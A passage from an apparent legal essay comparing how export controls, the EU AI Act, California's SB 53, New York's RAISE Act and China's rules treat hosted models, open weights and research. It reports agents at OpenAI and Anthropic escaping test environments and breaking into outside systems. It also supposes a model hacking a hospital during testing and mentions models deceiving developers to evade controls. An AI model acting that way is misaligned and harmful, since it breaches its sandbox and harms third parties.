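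According to the Just Security article, the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The company would then have the nearly impossible job of judging, within seconds, whether an answer is controlled, whether anyone has already published it, and what nationality the user is. Experts can take hours to decide whether an answer is controlled, and users can lie about their nationality. Civil penalties don't depend on fault, so a company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model.

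This theory could support a rule requiring providers to block a narrow class of answers, such as working attacks on particular systems. It gives little support to the June order, because Lutnick restricted the models by name and didn't say which answers were controlled or what items they related to. Rozenshtein thinks a complete ban might still be justified as a precaution if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers. That depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

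It also works badly for open weights. When someone in Brazil runs a downloaded model on a computer in Brazil, the answer never crosses a border and the developer never learns that it exists. The developer could be an exporter only for having released the weights, which the published exclusion protects.

### Informational materials

If the EAR don't cover hosted access, the government could try sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict many dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury has already used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But an exemption in the act, the Berman Amendment, keeps the President from using it to control "informational materials". The only equivalent in export law is the published exclusion.

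Legion argued that Fable was exempt informational material. This was probably not Legion's strongest argument, since Lutnick had relied on the export statute instead, but according to the Harvard essay, both the model and its answers could arguably qualify. The main difficulty is that the Treasury's sanctions rules limit the exemption to materials that already exist. A book qualifies easily, but Fable writes an answer only after a customer asks for it, so the answer looks more like a made-to-order service.

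A posted weights file is more like the book in this respect, because it is complete before anyone downloads it. This could matter for the sanctions that Treasury Secretary Bessent has threatened against Chinese developers. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot under the emergency act, Americans who wanted to keep downloading its models could claim the files are informational materials. Courts would then hear the same argument about weights as in the First Amendment cases, but they would be interpreting a statute instead of the Constitution.

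### Why hosted use was easier to restrict

Export control restricted the less risky way of offering a model and might have left the riskier way unregulated. Anthropic kept control of Fable and never gave customers the weights, yet it lost the right to serve foreigners. If it had posted Fable's weights on 11 June, it would have had a strong argument that they were published and therefore outside the EAR. Even if a judge had disagreed, the order would have come too late to recover the copies.

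One explanation is that an order is only useful if somebody can obey it, so officials will control hosted models even when open ones worry them more. Developers who notice this have a reason to publish their weights sooner, although those that make money from closed models are unlikely to do so.

The other explanation is the split between knowledge and use. Commerce followed it by leaving publication alone and regulating use. The result seems backwards because the exemption for publication now covers a file that also lets its recipients use the model. But the order departed from the split by stopping all use by foreigners, most of it harmless, instead of punishing misuse or blocking dangerous requests.

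The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could also have invoked the published exclusion for Fable, because the software was so widely available. This seems doubtful. The exclusion depends on the public being free to keep a copy or pass it on, and although anyone could buy access to Fable, nobody received a copy. The exclusion therefore favours a developer that gives up control of its software over one that keeps control.

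Commerce could change this by amending the exclusion, as it did for gun files that are ready for a 3D printer. A similar amendment could keep weights under control after publication if tests showed that the model had a defined dangerous ability. As a first step for AI models generally, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria in a temporary category of the control list, so that developers would know in advance what worries the government. Either change would be fairer than another confidential letter. But requiring a licence to post weights would raise the prior restraint question that the June order largely avoided, and the requirement would have to take effect before the developer uploaded the file.

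## How AI laws treat research and open release

Export controls mostly stop applying to a model once someone publishes it, whereas laws written specifically for AI tend not to regulate research but to impose duties on developers once a model reaches other people. The European Union, California, New York and China each define that point differently, so posting the same weights file can trigger duties in one place and none in another.

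### Two kinds of research in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies when a company places a model "on the market", that is, makes it available in the EU for the first time. It also applies when someone puts an AI system "into service", which can include a developer's own use. A system is a model combined with whatever makes it usable, such as an interface and tools.

Three provisions protect research:

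- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that someone builds and uses only for scientific research.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service.
- Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, so as to leave out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

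The first exclusion depends on why someone built the model, and the other two on when the work takes place. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the first is narrow. A company that trains a model with a hidden fault so that its researchers can practise finding it is doing science, but a company that uses a model to make its next product cheaper to run is not. Recital 25, one of the Act's introductory notes, supports this reading by keeping any other AI system used in research within the law, as published by the AI Act Explorer.

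The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law. That law treats work as scientific if it happens under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it treats scaling up a factory process as product development. Scale and purpose are reasonable criteria, but Pistillo admits that neither is decisive for AI. The particle accelerator at CERN is enormous but is used for pure science, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in a commercial model.

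It is also unclear whether the Act covers a powerful model that a company uses only internally. The company could argue that it doesn't, because the Act refers to putting *systems* into service but only to placing general-purpose *models* on the market. Pistillo answers with Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a company's products might therefore be covered, while one that only summarises staff meetings probably isn't.

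### When posting weights counts as supply

EU law is much clearer about downloads than American constitutional law is. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act lists direct download as one way to place a model on the market, alongside APIs and physical copies. According to Freshfields, the European Commission gives a public catalogue, hub or repository as another example. This applies even if the model is free. The Act therefore treats a company's weights file as a product it supplies, regardless of what the file might communicate.

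Under the AI Act, supplying a model counts only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", so it is debatable whether the rule covers universities. Wernick and Meding (2025) warn in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that academics who post models with their papers may become regulated providers. They think a court could treat the upload as a step after the research, since nobody needs to post a model to study it.

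I would not expect most scientists to recognise that description of their work.

 Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, because other people can't check the results without them.

Wernick and Meding also set out the arguments against their view. EU law protects academic freedom, research isn't normally a business, and EU product guidance treats occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists as non-commercial. They reply that the same guidance can cover non-profit bodies, depending on how regularly they supply something and why. Under that test, a professor who posts one model with a paper has a fairly good case, and a stronger one than a university institute that releases a new version every few months for companies to build on.

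The European Commission has also tried to exclude small academic models by setting a compute threshold. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission raised the threshold it had set in an earlier draft after deciding that some of its smaller example models, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. Most university labs benefit from the threshold only because their models are small.

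Wernick and Meding advise researchers to post models rather than complete systems, and to permit only research use. They concede that this advice works poorly for general-purpose models. A research-only licence would also probably forfeit the Act's open-source exemption, which requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model.

### What open-source developers escape

The exemption removes some paperwork, but only for models without "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

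| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators and for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to rebut this by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It can't cite its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. That is sensible for open weights, since people who download them can remove the safeguards.

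The Commission compares models with the most advanced ones, and says the level of ability it has in mind will change over time. An open model could therefore lose its systemic-risk status because closed models had improved, even though it could still do the same damage. Academic proposals for tiers have the same problem.

The Commission also expects developers to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including while people are using it. A developer can do little of this once other people have copies. The EU doesn't forbid open release of models with systemic risk, but developers have to do much of the compliance work before they upload the weights.

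### Agents that left the test environment

The exclusion for testing became controversial in 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The harm came from the testing itself, not from releasing the agents to the public.

On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Next Web put the size of the responsible unit at 36 people. Two companies had volunteered documents about incidents, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and formally requested information. The Commission asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run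 in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Some lawyers say the research exclusion exempts such testing from the Act. They have a good argument, because Article 2(8) expressly names testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg about the Commission's plans thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

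The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The Act defines such testing as trying a system out for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither company intended to test its agent on a stranger's servers, so the exception seems not to apply, even though the agents reached the real internet.

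The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on the market or was placed there later. Its guidelines treat all of a developer's versions of a model as the same model, from the start of the main training run until people stop using it. A company testing a new version of a product it already sells would therefore struggle to call the work pre-release research, while one that tested a wholly new model and never released it would have a much stronger defence. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

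Even if the companies are right, Article 2(8) requires them to follow other EU law while they test. That requirement offers little protection against accidents, since laws against hacking usually require intent.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin that month or in January. The Commission has also asked whether any of the victims were based in the EU. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

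### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Pistillo contrasts this explicit rule on internal use with the EU's uncertain one.

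The law defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Posting weights clearly qualifies, because anyone who downloads them can copy and modify the model. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so a developer can let safety testers examine a model without having deployed it.

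Under SB 53, a frontier developer that deploys a new model must publish a report describing the model and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers don't need permission to release a model, and no official can stop the release. These requirements are closer to the notice that publishers of encryption code had to send from 2000 than to the licences Bernstein challenged. They are also much easier for open-weight developers to meet than those of the vetoed SB 1047 would have been.

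SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of these incidents might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone might meet neither condition.

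The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in 2027, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

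The 2025 bill also said that accredited colleges and universities were not large developers to the extent that they did academic research. SB 53 has no similar exemption and relies on its thresholds to exclude most academics. New York's approach protects a university however large its model is, but someone would have to decide whether posting the weights is part of academic research or something the university does afterwards, a question that worries Wernick and Meding.

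The exemption makes more sense as a way to protect inquiry than as a way to prevent harm, since a dangerous file is just as dangerous when a professor posts it. The bill did address one possible abuse of the exemption, because a company that received all of a university's rights in a model would take on the developer's duties.

### Services to the public in China

China's 2023 measures on generative AI come closest to regulating only use. They apply to people who use the technology to offer services to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use it without offering such a service. An earlier draft also covered research and development, but officials removed this before the measures took effect.

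Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details with the government. In practice this covers public chatbots, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Offering a model through an API can also count as a service. A business that downloads weights and uses them to build a public chatbot is providing a service, but it isn't clear that a person who only posts the weights is.

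As written, Chinese law may give developers more freedom to post weights than to run a website that uses them. In practice, however, the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights by legal or other means, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Chinese developers also train some political restrictions into the weights before release.

Chinese leaders haven't decided how long to allow this. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security and controllability, and the 2023 measures give development and security equal emphasis. Open models win Chinese companies users and attention abroad, and they undercut expensive American rivals. Officials could give those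 benefits less weight if an open model made serious attacks on Chinese networks easier.

Webster considers that danger a more likely reason for a crackdown than dissidents using open models against the Communist Party. The strongest models need expensive hardware, and anyone who wanted to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to use closely monitored platforms. This argument seems persuasive, though it depends partly on hardware staying expensive. The reported plans for export controls on advanced Chinese weights suggest that at least some officials are already considering limits.

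### A voluntary review in Washington

The US federal government has no comparable law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers of certain advanced models to let the government examine them for up to 30 days before release. The review focuses on hacking and other threats to national security. The order says it creates no mandatory licence or approval, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

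The firm doubts that the review is entirely voluntary. Anthropic had given the government an early look at Fable 5, but Commerce still restricted the model ten days after the order. A company that refused might reasonably expect worse. Reports that officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 also suggest that an invitation can put some pressure on a company.

Open-weight models made by American companies are reportedly exempt from the US frontier model review. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell where the exemption ends. For example, it may or may not cover a model that a company first offers as a hosted service and whose weights it plans to release later.

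The exemption respects publication, but it leaves out the releases for which a check beforehand matters most, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

### One university model under five sets of rules

Suppose a university lab gets time on a public supercomputer and trains a language model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that takes:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

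The lab spends three months testing the model privately, then posts the weights under an open-source licence. The table shows what the lab would have to do under each set of rules, assuming the rules apply to it.

| Rules | Training and private testing | Posting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Possibly notify the Commission before training; testing is mostly excluded | Full systemic-risk duties, if posting is a commercial activity |
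| California's SB 53 | Nothing, because the model is below 10²⁶ operations | Nothing, for the same reason |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing, because the Act uses the same threshold as SB 53 | Nothing, for the same reason |
| China's 2023 measures | Nothing | Probably nothing, unless the lab also offers a public service |
| US federal review | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |

Only the EU might regulate this model, and it might do so early. The Commission tells developers to estimate their computation before the main training run and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to pass 10²⁵ operations. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. A lab that plans from the start to post the weights would therefore be wise to notify the Commission, while a lab with no such plan has a good reason not to,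 though it would have to reconsider if it later decided to post them.

After notifying the Commission, the lab could argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones and poses no systemic risk. It might well win, but the duties would apply while the Commission considered the argument. If the lab had used half as much computation, the model would have fallen below the threshold. The lab would then have needed only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk anyway. It might not have needed even those if posting the model wasn't a commercial activity.

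If the model used six times as much computation, it would also pass California's threshold, and the lab would have to publish a report when it posted the weights. A large research university can have more than $500 million in revenue, so it might also face the duties that legislators designed for companies such as OpenAI.

### Harm before anyone releases anything

Suppose that during the three months of private testing, the lab connects its model to software tools to measure its hacking skills, and the model gets onto the internet and breaks into a hospital's computers. Or suppose a student copies the weights to a personal computer, and a thief posts them online.

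Most of these rules would have required the lab to do little or nothing to prevent either accident. The EU's duty to reduce risks throughout a model's life might apply if the lab later put the model on the market, but by then the hospital would already have suffered the damage. In the theft, the lab would never have supplied the model to anyone, even though people all over the world could now run it. The university might still have to pay under ordinary negligence and data protection laws.

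Unreleased models pose a further risk at large companies, which can use them internally for months to write code or help design their successors. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. California requires large developers to plan for the dangers of such use. In the EU, whether the AI Act covers it depends on how the courts read Recital 97.

Lawmakers could deal with these risks without restricting what researchers study or publish. Virologists may investigate dangerous germs and usually publish what they find, but they must follow laboratory safety rules. Similar rules for AI could require researchers to store weights securely and test dangerous abilities on isolated computers, whether or not anyone intended to release the model. Such rules would fit the distinction between regulating knowledge and regulating use quite well, because running an agent that can break into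 computers is a use of it, even for research.
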